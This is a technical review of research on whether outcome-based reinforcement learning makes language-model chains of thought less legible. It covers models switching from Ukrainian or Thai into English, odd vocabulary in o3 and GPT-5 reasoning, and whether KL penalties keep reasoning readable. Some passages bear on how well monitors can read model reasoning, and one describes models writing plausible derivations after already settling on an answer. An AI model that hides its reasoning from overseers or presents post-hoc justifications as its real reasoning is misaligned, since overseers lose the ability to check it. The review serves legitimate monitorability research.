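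The starting model largely determined which languages collapsed. OLMo-2-1B, which had trained almost entirely on English, switched to English in all five languages. Llama kept 94.1% Chinese words on the Chinese problems and 84.1% Thai on the Thai ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 99.3% Ukrainian but only 8.3% Thai, the reverse of Llama's pattern on these two lower-resource languages. After 2,000 steps on Korean grade-school problems alone, Qwen still wrote 94% of its words in Korean. Adding harder problems to the training lowered that share to 14.5% and raised accuracy on competition problems from 27.1% to 46.7%. On the same competition problems, supervised fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the combined set kept the reasoning 94.5% Korean but reached only 30.9% accuracy.

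The researchers tried several ways to stop the switch in the Ukrainian run.

| Training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 82.9% | 16.0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| Added reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| Added bonus if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% | 11.9% |
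| Mostly English responses discarded | 63.8% | 88.0% | 13.0% |
| Sampling temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 16.0% |
| Problems in four languages | 63.5% | 79.6% | 19.0% |

Every remedy kept the mix of languages close to what it had been before training, but lost a third to a half of the accuracy gain. Lowering the temperature lost the least. It works without a rule about language because it makes rare English responses rarer, and GRPO can't reinforce responses that it never samples.

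The remedies in the table don't include a KL penalty. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* gives no KL coefficient and says only that its settings are slightly modified from those of another project, SimpleRL, so the collapse isn't evidence for or against the penalty. In theory, an effective penalty would have resisted much of the collapse. On a problem that the starting model solves half the time, the ideal policy under the penalty can at most double the share of English responses, but English rose from 16% of the words to 97%.

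Other teams saw the same drift. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing the reward for language consistency led a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer every question in English, and *LANG* (2026) reports a pronounced drift into English after the same change. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), a model's reasoning was 47% in English and 42% in Chinese at the start, and 83% in English by the second pass through the training data. Here outcome training reduced language mixing, the opposite of its effect on R1-Zero, although terms from the question's language still appeared in the English text.

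This kind of drift makes reasoning easier to read for an English-speaking overseer but harder for the Ukrainian speaker who asked the question. The model has moved to another ordinary language that it handles better, which is quite different from drifting into gibberish. The evidence supports the modest claim that a model under outcome training readily switches from one human language to another when that helps it answer, and that the language it switches to depends on what it learned before.

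A reward for reasoning in the target language can reinforce only what the model already does some of the time, so the initial model must at least occasionally reason in that language, as *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) points out. With such rewards, models trained on many languages reasoned consistently in the language of the question, but models rewarded for reasoning in English scored 6.6 percentage points higher.

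Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, reduced the loss of accuracy by changing the language gradually. They first trained a model on English solutions with 30% of the steps translated. During reinforcement learning, a correct response earned a bonus of 0.1 if enough of its steps were in the target language, and the threshold rose from 10% to 95% as the model improved. On a multilingual mathematics test, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 38.3% accuracy over five languages, compared with 40.0% after training for correct answers alone, which left nearly all the reasoning in English. With a reward for target-language responses but no gradual schedule, the average was 31.8%, so how much accuracy is lost in making reasoning readable depends a good deal on the training method.

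In this project, the researchers found that the KL penalty slowed the model's switch to its readers' language. The reference model wrote mostly in English, so moving towards Thai or Korean increased the divergence. The researchers replaced the reference with the current policy whenever the KL loss passed 0.2, and set β to 0.001. Removing both the penalty and the replacements hurt performance, but that test doesn't show the effect of removing either one alone. The language reward raised the measured share of Thai without always making responses readable, because the language-detection program accepted some unreadable mixtures of Thai and other text.

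### Small models trained on answers alone

Sullivan and Koller looked for drift within a single language, where counting words doesn't help. They trained three small pretrained models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained each model with DAPO, using a reward for the final answer, and separately with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. With five seeds for each model and method, they had 30 trained models to compare.

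To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and asked three small instruction-tuned models to guess the final answer. These models saw the partial reasoning but not the question, so they couldn't solve the problem themselves. A guess counted as a success if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

The researchers then subtracted the readers' success on the fine-tuned models from their success on the DAPO models and took the area under the resulting curve. A negative figure means the reasoning from outcome training was harder to follow. Because the figure is an area, −0.24 doesn't mean a gap of 24 percentage points.

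| Model | Accuracy after DAPO | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Legibility difference | Difference at similar accuracy | Difference when sibling models read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

The gap remained when the researchers compared checkpoints from the two methods with nearly the same accuracy. Llama and Gemma got fewer answers right after DAPO, and reasoning that goes wrong is probably harder to predict, so lower accuracy could have explained the gap.

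Two examples from the traces illustrate what the numbers measure. In one problem, Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. The Llama model trained with DAPO wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and gave the correct answer, 23. The subtraction is backwards, but the reward was the same as for 25 − 2. In another problem, about the sheep in three cities, the model called the sum for two of the cities the total for all three, then added the third city and again got the right answer. A reader can follow both solutions but has to work out what the model meant. The models did depend on what they wrote. Replacing Llama's reasoning with a chain of similar length from another problem cut the probability of its original answer by about 0.6 to 0.7.

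Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between the models to how new the task was to each. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, but it tended to continue past its answer and invent further questions. About two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and the researchers argue that a model that has to discover new ways of reasoning also picks up new ways of using words. This is plausible, and the cross-lingual results with harder problems support it, but three models that also differ in pretraining are too few to establish it. Gemma learned least and drifted less than Llama, which the researchers attribute to a lack of correct answers to reinforce. With that addition, the theory can explain little drift both on tasks that are too easy and on tasks that are too hard.

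In the last column, the readers were models trained by the same method from other seeds. Outcome-trained Llama and Gemma models read one another's reasoning less well than the fine-tuned models did, so the runs seem to have drifted in different directions. Clark and colleagues saw similar behaviour across seeds when the objective favoured neither form. If such drift is partly accidental, a monitor that has learned to read one model's reasoning may not be able to read that of the next model trained on the same problems.

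The experiment can't show what a KL penalty would have done, because probably none of the runs had one. DAPO as published has no KL term, and the appendix lists learning rates, group sizes, temperatures and clipping limits but no KL coefficient. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of outcome training. The fine-tuned models imitated clear written solutions, and some of the gap may exist because this made their reasoning easier to read. A comparison with the untrained models' reasoning would have separated the two effects. The paper also includes a theorem that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach, but these experiments don't test it.

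### Odd words in frontier models

The strangest examples come from OpenAI's models. The chains of thought of o3, a 2025 reasoning model, contain phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined o3 together with OpenAI and found the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common on graduate-level science questions than in tests for scheming, so strange test scenarios don't explain them. Excerpts from GPT-5 look similar. Sullivan and Koller reprint one that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." It comes from an evaluation by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities.

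GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from 2026, drifted toward using other scripts in its reasoning. OpenAI's system card reports Apollo's finding that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones, so a reader with a dictionary could recover much of the meaning. They were more frequent when the model was repeating itself in loops.

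It is unclear whether such text helps the model. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, removed the illegible parts of some chains, and performance fell considerably, according to Sullivan and Koller. The model may have been using the strange words. Or the shortened text may have been unlike anything the model normally continues from, which would hurt performance even if the words meant nothing.

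Meta writes in *CWM* (2025), its report on a coding model, that gibberish usually earns lower rewards and becomes rarer early in training. It can increase later, especially in long software engineering tasks, when some responses that contain it succeed and training reinforces them. One would expect this from a method that gives every token of a successful response the same credit. A third of the data in Meta's main reinforcement learning run consisted of supervised examples for the model to imitate, which should restrain drift.

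Transcripts from o3 and the GPT-5 models show that reasoning in capable models can become strange. OpenAI hasn't published the objectives it used for these models, so we can't tell from the transcripts whether a KL penalty was in use or would have helped.

### Is drift the default?

Researchers disagree about what these cases have in common. One view is that outcome training produces drift unless developers prevent it. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, suggested that such training may remove models' incentive to stay legible. Sullivan and Koller proved that outcome training permits unlimited drift from human language, whereas supervised fine-tuning doesn't. They point out that this doesn't show that outcome training causes drift. Their proof constructs a policy that always gives the right answer after the least human-like reasoning available, and there is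 no reason to think that training would find that policy.

People who hold this view also point out that before safety training, o3's reasoning had few of the repeated strings, but some words had already acquired new meanings, and their use kept changing as training went on. They don't find readable models reassuring, because a developer may have trained the reasoning directly or started from readable transcripts. Anthropic, for instance, has said that it trained its models' reasoning directly until Claude 4.5, and that later models still began by imitating transcripts from earlier ones.

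The opposing view is that readability depends mainly on the model's starting point and on details of the training. No other company's models produce reasoning that looks as strange as o3's, even those that are more capable or probably had more reinforcement learning. The GPT-5 models may resemble o3 because they learned from its transcripts, which would make all these examples a single case of drift. On this view, o3's vocabulary came from a flaw in one training process, and a better process would remove it without a tradeoff.

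Supporters of this second view also argue that much of what looks like a new code is ordinary human shorthand. Late in a long chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3.2 drops verbs and shortens animal names, writing "Dg" for "Dog". This would save a person taking notes a keystroke, but a length penalty would not favor it, because "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. The model also sometimes writes a wrong Chinese character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically. Both habits suggest that the model is imitating hurried human notes from its pretraining data.

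The two sides are closer than they appear. Neither claims that models are inventing a language from nothing, and both accept that o3's repeated strings were probably useless. They disagree about whether models that stay readable are evidence against drift being the default. Transcripts can't refute the claim that drift is the default if its supporters attribute every readable model to hidden help, nor the opposite claim if its supporters attribute every strange model to faulty training. Both sides have cited R1 as evidence. In Jose's measurements, where a higher score means less legible text, R1-Zero scored 4.59 and R1 scored 4.30. Either R1 was still fairly illegible after all of DeepSeek's countermeasures, or R1-Zero was never as bad as its reputation. Some people who have read many of R1's transcripts find them quite clear and distrust both scores.

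The controlled experiments support part of each view. Clark and colleagues' models settled on arbitrary habits when the reward didn't depend on a choice of wording, so some drift does seem to happen without any flaw in the training. But the cross-lingual experiments show that two models can go in opposite directions under the same reward, depending on what they learned beforehand. None of the controlled experiments produced anything like o3's vocabulary. Small shifts in wording and meaning look like a normal result of outcome training, but the case that gibberish is also normal is much weaker.

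Wording inherited from a model's starting point is also hard to distinguish from drift during training, because developers often train a new model on the output of an earlier one. For CWM, Meta ran reinforcement learning on software tasks, fine-tuned the original model on the best successful transcripts, and repeated the process. Over three main rounds, the fine-tuned model's success rate rose from 30% to 43%. Any habit of wording in the selected transcripts would have become part of the next starting point, and a KL penalty measured from there would discourage the model from dropping it.

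Models' replies to users offer a little more evidence, though they aren't reasoning. Clark and colleagues measured features that make English hard to process, such as rare word pairs and missing relative pronouns, in the replies of 14 models. They translated each reply into Japanese and back to get a plainer version with the same content, then compared the two. In the Olmo family of open models, the difference grew from the pretrained model to the instruction-tuned one and again to the reasoning model. This fits the idea that later training moves language away from ordinary usage, although the reasoning model's training differed in more ways than its reward. The trend isn't inevitable, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features.

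## Whether holding the language fixed limits what a model can learn

A penalty that keeps reasoning readable is of little use to developers if it also stops the model from learning. Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on a model's drift from human language also limits the reward it can earn. They conclude that outcome training can't keep improving the most capable models without more and more drift. The proof is correct, but it depends on a definition of drift that has little to do with reasoning.

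### The theorem

Sullivan and Koller treat human language as a probability distribution P over pairs of a chain of thought z and an answer y, given a problem x. A model π is a distribution over the same pairs. They define the model's language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z,y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

This is forward KL, averaged over what people would write, and it covers the reasoning and the answer together. The reward depends only on the answer. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and texts of limited length. It also assumes that people, and every model under consideration, have a nonzero probability of producing each possible pair of reasoning and answer, which implies that people sometimes give wrong answers to any given problem.

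Their Theorem 3 states that for every limit on drift there is a looser limit that allows a higher reward. The proof starts with the best model within some limit. This model must sometimes give wrong answers, because a model that never gave wrong answers would have infinite drift: people sometimes give them, and the model would assign them zero probability. A mixture that occasionally answers as that error-free model would, and otherwise as the original does, earns more reward than the original and still has finite drift. Since the original was the best model within the limit, the mixture must lie outside it.

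The proof holds for reasoning of any length, even a single token before the answer, so this argument does not depend on the chain of thought.

### Drift without any change in the reasoning

Suppose people get a problem right 95% of the time and a model gets it right more often. The model's correct solutions use the same wording as people's, in the same proportions, and its mistakes match people's mistakes in the same way. Its divergence from human language then depends only on how often it is wrong.

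| Model's error rate | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| One in a million | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Zero | Infinite | 0.05 |

Forward KL grows without bound as the errors disappear, but each tenfold cut in errors adds only about 0.12 nats. With a limit of half a nat, this model could still reduce its errors to roughly one in a million. The theorem holds here, but the lost reward is negligible and the reasoning is entirely ordinary. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they don't establish how steeply reward falls as the limit on drift tightens.

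The counterpart of Theorem 3 is false for reverse KL, the divergence that KL penalties in training normally aim to limit. The following calculation is not in Sullivan and Koller's paper. The filtered model described earlier earns full reward at a reverse divergence of ln(1/p), where p is the reference's success rate, and this is finite whenever p is above zero. Once the limit on drift reaches the average of ln(1/p) over all the problems, a model can already earn the best possible reward, so loosening the limit further gains nothing.

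A tighter limit does cost reward, and the cost can be computed. The smallest reverse divergence at which a policy can succeed with probability μ is

$$\mu \ln\frac{\mu}{p} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}$$

The ideal policy reaches this minimum because it changes only the balance between correct and wrong responses. If the reference solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a 50% success rate requires a KL divergence of 2.8 nats, 90% requires 5.9, and 100% requires 6.9. Training may not find such a policy, but the reward doesn't rule it out.

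### Problems that people can't solve

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, but point to problems that people struggle to solve. Human reasoning about these problems mostly leads to wrong answers. If a model kept writing that reasoning but gave the right answers, it would attach correct answers to incorrect arguments. The words in those arguments could no longer mean what they usually mean, so the language would have drifted too.

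That holds for a model that reproduces human reasoning in its usual proportions, mistakes included. But a model could write only the rare reasoning that works. If people solve a problem once in a million attempts, a model that always writes what the successful people would write has a reverse divergence of 13.8 nats from human language, and every word keeps its usual meaning.

Finding an argument is also much harder than following one. Sullivan and Koller cite the disproof of the unit distance conjecture as an example of AI solving long-standing mathematical problems. The conjecture concerns how often a single distance can recur among points in a plane. Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and other mathematicians have published remarks on the disproof, so people could evidently follow an argument they had not found themselves. However, the chain of thought behind the finished proof may have been far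 messier than the proof itself.

The reply is strongest for problems where almost nothing a person would write leads to the answer. A model might then need new concepts, and limiting its divergence from the reference model could greatly reduce its reward. Even so, the new text could still be legible. Mathematicians define new concepts in ordinary sentences that a reader can follow, even though nobody would have predicted them.

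### A few decisive tokens

Even if the ideal policy needs so little divergence, a penalty might still slow learning because of where that divergence falls. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied this in a setting small enough to inspect token by token. They trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out the steps in a fixed layout. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum.

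The model usually failed at a handful of places. After training on numbers of up to five digits, for example, it tended to close a bracket after the fifth digit when it should have written a comma and gone on to the sixth. Vassoyan and colleagues call such places critical tokens. A mistake at one of them always led to a wrong sum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pretrained model's certainty at critical tokens was 0.33 below its average on other tokens after training on numbers of up to three digits, and 0.13 below after training on up to seven.

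An ordinary KL penalty discourages the comma just as it would discourage any other departure from the pretrained model. The researchers therefore multiplied each token's log-ratio by a weight:

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k}$$

Here H is the entropy of the pretrained model's prediction at that position, H_max is the highest possible entropy, and k is an exponent, which is 150 in the main experiment. A token keeps 86% of its penalty when the pretrained model's certainty is 0.999, but less than a billionth of it when the certainty is 0.87.

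They tested this on a model pretrained on numbers of up to seven digits. Before reinforcement learning, it correctly added two eight-digit numbers 48.8% of the time, and scored 69.0% when one of the numbers could be shorter. During training on eight-digit numbers, the weighted penalty led to significantly higher accuracy than the ordinary one. The probability of the correct critical token rose and stayed high under the weighted penalty, but often fell back to its starting level under the ordinary one. In a further test with nine random seeds, exponents from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the ordinary penalty, with wide error margins, and an exponent of 10,000 did far worse.

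The penalty's coefficient in the main comparison was 5, or 125 times *DeepSeekMath*'s and 5,000 times R1-Zero's. By the formula for the ideal policy, a coefficient of 5 multiplies the odds of success by only 1.22, which would raise a success rate of 48.8% to about 54% and one of 69.0% to about 73%. These figures are rough because Vassoyan and colleagues used a different training method from the one behind the formula, but they suggest that the ordinary penalty was strong enough to prevent most learning anywhere in the text. Vassoyan and colleagues didn't test whether an ordinary penalty with a smaller coefficient would have worked as well as the weighted one.

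Their remedy, a penalty weighted by certainty, would also weaken the protection of readable language. In ordinary prose, a model is often uncertain because several wordings would work. The penalty would be nearly zero at those points, so it would do little to prevent an odd word there.

### Does training find what the reference could not?

A divergence of ln(1/p) is small only if the reference sometimes solves the problem. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) examined how often trained models solve questions that their starting models don't. They gave eight trained models and their starting models the same questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at each, and recorded which ones each model solved at least once. In every comparison, the trained model lost more questions than it gained. The second version of ProRL's model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved,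 but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

Most of the improvement was in reliability. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL's model solved 96% in a single attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models solved all of them. ProRL's model also showed gains beyond reliability on three other kinds of puzzle, where it still led at the largest number of attempts shown.

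ProRL used a KL penalty, but the penalty can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO, whose published form has no KL term. On four of six mathematics benchmarks, this training made more questions unsolvable within 256 attempts than it made solvable. Supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset produced no net loss on any of the six. This result fits a theoretical analysis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), in which a policy trained without a KL term collapses to whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start. Removing the penalty therefore doesn't by itself lead a model to unfamiliar solutions.

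Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, checked apparent discoveries more closely, using 20 released models with up to 32 billion parameters. Yang counted the problems that a trained model solved after its starting model had finished eight attempts, all wrong, then subtracted the reverse cases. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled the models or read their solutions. Eight failures are also weak evidence that the starting model cannot solve a problem, since a model that succeeds once in twenty tries will fail all eight about two times in three.

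These results suggest that most of what such models learn is compatible with a tight limit on drift. A problem that the reference solves once in 16,384 attempts needs only 9.7 nats of drift. Some of those rare successes may be lucky guesses, in which case sound reasoning is even rarer and would need more drift. The studies also cover fairly small models, and training frontier models may depend much more on solutions that the starting model would almost never write.

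### Changing the divergence

Some researchers want to keep a penalty but make it preserve more of what the starting model could do. *The Choice of Divergence* proposes DPH-RL, which sorts the problems before training. The researchers sample the starting model eight times on each problem and set aside those it nearly always solves, with a threshold of six correct attempts for a Llama model and seven for Qwen models. On those problems, the only training objective is to keep the policy close to stored correct responses from the starting model, using forward KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. On the other problems, training uses the reward with no penalty.

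The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions by writing database queries. They tested it on Bird, the benchmark it was trained for, and on Spider, a related one. The table gives the percentage of questions solved within the stated number of attempts.

| Training | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 8 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 68.8 | 93.2 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 66.2 | 80.6 |
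| DAPO | 60.0 | 67.2 | 76.7 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 69.8 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 70.1 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 70.5 | 84.1 |

With a coefficient of 0.01, the reverse-KL penalty matched DAPO's accuracy on a single attempt. Above 0.02, the model no longer did better than DAPO. When the researchers tested the same models on mathematics, reverse KL did worst, averaging 48.5% compared with 52.6% for DAPO, 61.0% for DPH-RL with forward KL and 60.4% before training. That result is hard to reconcile with the view, which Lambert sets out, that reverse KL tends to preserve a model's earlier knowledge.

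DPH-RL changes both the divergence and the problems to which the penalty applies, so its results don't isolate the effect of the KL direction. Other tests are less favourable to forward KL and Jensen-Shannon. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than was useful. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) added a Jensen-Shannon penalty and an ordinary KL penalty separately to GRPO and tested each on two models and four benchmarks. The Jensen-Shannon penalty improved five of the eight scores and lowered three. The ordinary KL penalty improved three, lowered one and left four unchanged, which is more evidence that a penalty need not reduce accuracy. Neither penalty prevented training from collapsing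 later.

DPH-RL has a more basic weakness for keeping reasoning readable, because it removes the penalty on hard problems, where Sullivan and Koller expect the most drift, and because forward KL barely depends on how strange a new wording is. Rehearsing ordinary solutions to easy problems might still keep the model's language ordinary elsewhere, but *The Choice of Divergence* doesn't measure readability.

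A penalty that compares only correct responses may be a better fit. It ignores the balance between right and wrong responses, so it doesn't count the ln(1/p) of KL that success requires. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such a penalty, called CoKL, on a small artificial task with several right answers. CoKL kept accuracy high and preserved the reference's mix of correct answers, while the other penalties either reduced accuracy or let the mix change more. CoKL uses forward KL, and a version using reverse KL would probably discourage strange language better.

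### When the cost is small and when it is large

How much an ordinary KL penalty limits learning depends mainly on its coefficient and on how often the reference model already succeeds. Dymetman's formula gives the success rate the reference model would need for the ideal policy to reach 50%.

| Coefficient β | Starting success rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 10^434 |
| 0.04 | 1 in 72 billion |
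| 0.1 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 5 | 45% |

For a problem that the reference solves once in a thousand tries, the ideal success rate is 96% at β = 0.1, but only 0.7% at 0.5. At commonly used coefficients, the objective itself therefore barely lowers the ideal success rate on any problem that training has a realistic chance of solving. Actual training can still lose more, as when a small penalty lowered the reward of the terminal agents in *Tmax*. *ARMOR* (2026) tested coefficients up to 1.0 on models that had reached the point of over-optimisation, and concluded that reverse KL was not enough to make training both stable and productive.

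The KL penalty should grow when a model builds new skills on top of one another over a long run. Problems late in the run may have solutions that the original model would have written once in 10^50 attempts. Learning to produce them means diverging from a frozen reference by 115 nats. The penalty for this is 4.6 at β = 0.04, which is more than the reward for a correct answer, but only 0.12 at β = 0.001. Refreshing the reference during training would avoid most of the penalty, but would also let the language drift.

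A penalty also limits what a model can learn when the readable way of solving a problem is less accurate, as it was for the Llama model that switched from Ukrainian to English. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent the switch would probably have reduced the gain in accuracy, as the language rewards did.

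## Whether the reference supervises the reasoning or only its style

A developer who uses a KL penalty may give up some accuracy, and in return gets a score for every token of the reasoning. Outcome training gives only one score per response. The penalty can therefore look like a cheap form of process supervision, with no need for a person or a second model to judge the steps. The argument that it supervises only style runs as follows:

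1. The KL penalty scores every token.
2. For a given policy, the score depends only on how usual the token is for the reference model.
3. A usual token can be wrong, and an unusual one can be right.
4. Process supervision is feedback that tells good reasoning steps from bad ones.
5. So the penalty is dense feedback, but it isn't process supervision.

The argument is sound as a point about definitions. But its third premise establishes only that whether a step is usual doesn't always match whether it is correct. If mismatches are rare, a penalty on unusual steps could still be a useful check on the reasoning.

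### A fluent mistake and an odd success

Suppose the problem is to solve 5 − (x − 3) = 2, which gives x = 6. One policy writes:

> Removing the brackets gives 5 − x − 3 = 2. So 2 − x = 2, and x = 0.

Another policy has picked up "unbr" for removing brackets, "m" for minus and "q" for equals:

> unbr 5 m x + 3 q 2, 8 m x q 2, x q 6

The fluent derivation has a sign error, because the minus in front of the brackets should have turned −3 into +3. The odd derivation is correct throughout. With made-up but plausible probabilities, the log-ratios might look like this:

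| Derivation | Token | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, wrong | "−" before the 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Fluent, wrong | All others together | | | 0.4 |
| Odd, correct | "unbr" | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 6.9 |
| Odd, correct | First "m" | 0.5 | 0.001 | 6.2 |
| Odd, correct | First "q" | 0.5 | 0.005 | 4.6 |
| Odd, correct | Three later uses of "m" and "q" | 0.9 each | 0.3 each | 3.3 |
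| Odd, correct | "+" before the 3 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Odd, correct | All others together | | | 0.4 |

The totals are 2.0 nats for the wrong derivation and 21.5 for the correct one. If the software sums the penalty over tokens, a β above about 0.05 gives the wrong derivation the higher net score, even though only the correct one earns the reward of 1. Process supervision would penalize the sign error but none of the steps in the correct, though odd, derivation.

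Still, the sign error has by far the largest log-ratio in the fluent derivation. The reference gives the wrong sign a probability of only 0.1 because it usually gets signs right, not because of style.

### What a competent reference can catch

A model that has learned from human reasoning has also learned much about which steps follow from which. After "8 − x = 2", it will nearly always continue with x = 6. If a policy writes "x = 41" half the time where the reference would write it once in 10,000 tries, the log-ratio is 8.5 nats, more than for any symbol in the odd derivation. The penalty therefore discourages both non sequiturs and strange notation. A developer can't tell from the log-ratio alone which of the two caused it, but one who wants neither may not mind.

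The KL penalty measures change from the reference, whether the change makes the reasoning better or worse. If the reference chooses the right sign 90% of the time, a policy that does the same has no divergence at that token. A policy that drops to 80% has a divergence of 0.044 nats, and one that improves to 99% has a divergence of 0.071 nats. The penalty is therefore largest for the 99% policy, which process supervision would rank first.

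Errors that the reference also makes add nothing to the penalty, provided the policy makes them no more often. The penalty can resist new errors, which outcome training introduces because they don't harm the answer. Sullivan and Koller's outcome-trained model wrote "2 - 25 = 23" on its way to a correct answer, and a competent reference would seldom put those numbers in that order. The penalty would be the same whether that line was bad reasoning or an odd way of writing a subtraction.

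### The reference conditioned on success

The better argument that the penalty does more than constrain style comes from how it combines with the reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the whole objective as a problem of updating beliefs. The reference model is the prior, the factor exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the ideal policy is the posterior. When β is small, that posterior is close to the filtered model, which is the reference conditioned on a correct answer.

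Conditioning on success changes the probability of individual steps as well as whole responses. By Bayes' rule, for a step s after the text so far,

$$\pi_{\text{filtered}}(s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\times\frac{P(\text{success after } s)}{P(\text{success before } s)}$$

where both chances of success are the reference's own. Suppose the reference goes on to the right answer 95% of the time after the right sign and 2% of the time after the wrong one, when a second error happens to cancel the first. Its overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.857. In the filtered model, the wrong sign's probability falls from 10% to 0.002/0.857, or 0.23%. Nobody labelled a step, yet bad steps have become rare.

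Rewarding the correct answer discourages wrong signs, since they seldom lead to 6. Two errors that cancel do lead to 6, but they are rare among the reference's solutions that reach it, so the KL penalty discourages them. Without the penalty, a policy that always made both errors would earn as much reward as one that made neither. So in theory the reference influences how sound the reasoning is as well as how it is worded.

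Lambert points out that the equivalence behind this reading holds only when the KL penalty is in the objective, so it doesn't describe recipes that dropped the penalty. The equivalence does extend to agents, for which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result over whole sequences of states. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that in practice, an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with training without one and stopping at the same divergence.

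A deeper objection is that conditioning on a correct answer keeps every chain of thought that ends in one, including those that got there by luck. Suppose the reference reasons soundly in 1% of its attempts at a hard question with four options, and otherwise reasons badly and picks an option at random. Of every 100 attempts, about 26 end in the right answer, and only one of those is sound. The filtered model would always be right, but its reasoning would be sound in only about 4% of responses. If the answer were instead a whole number from 0 to 999, as on the AIME, guesses would almost never succeed, and the reasoning would be sound in about 91% of responses.

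A real policy can't guess correctly on every new question, because it would have to know which guess is right. It can know this when it has another way to get the answer, such as memory or a hint in the prompt. It may then settle on the answer first and write a plausible derivation afterward. If the reference recalls an answer and justifies it in 5% of attempts, and works it out in 1%, the filtered model keeps that five-to-one ratio, and all of these chains may be in ordinary English.

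Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can go wrong, which are choosing a bad target distribution and failing to reach a good one. Mode collapse is mostly a failure to reach the target. But the target includes chains of thought that reach the right answer by luck or justify it after the fact, so better optimisation would reproduce them more faithfully. Removing them requires information that is in neither the answer key nor the reference model's probabilities.

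### When a log-ratio does score the steps

A similar-looking formula really does produce scores for steps, which makes it easy to credit the KL penalty with more than it does. The method is known as implicit process reward, and the score of a token is

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here π_φ is a language model trained to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. The log-ratio has the same form as in the KL penalty, but training adds it to the reward instead of subtracting it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) classifies such methods separately from models trained on annotated steps, because the methods infer their scores from weaker signals such as outcomes.

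Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain why the log-ratio can carry this information. They studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. For the ideal policy π*, they show that

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})} = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

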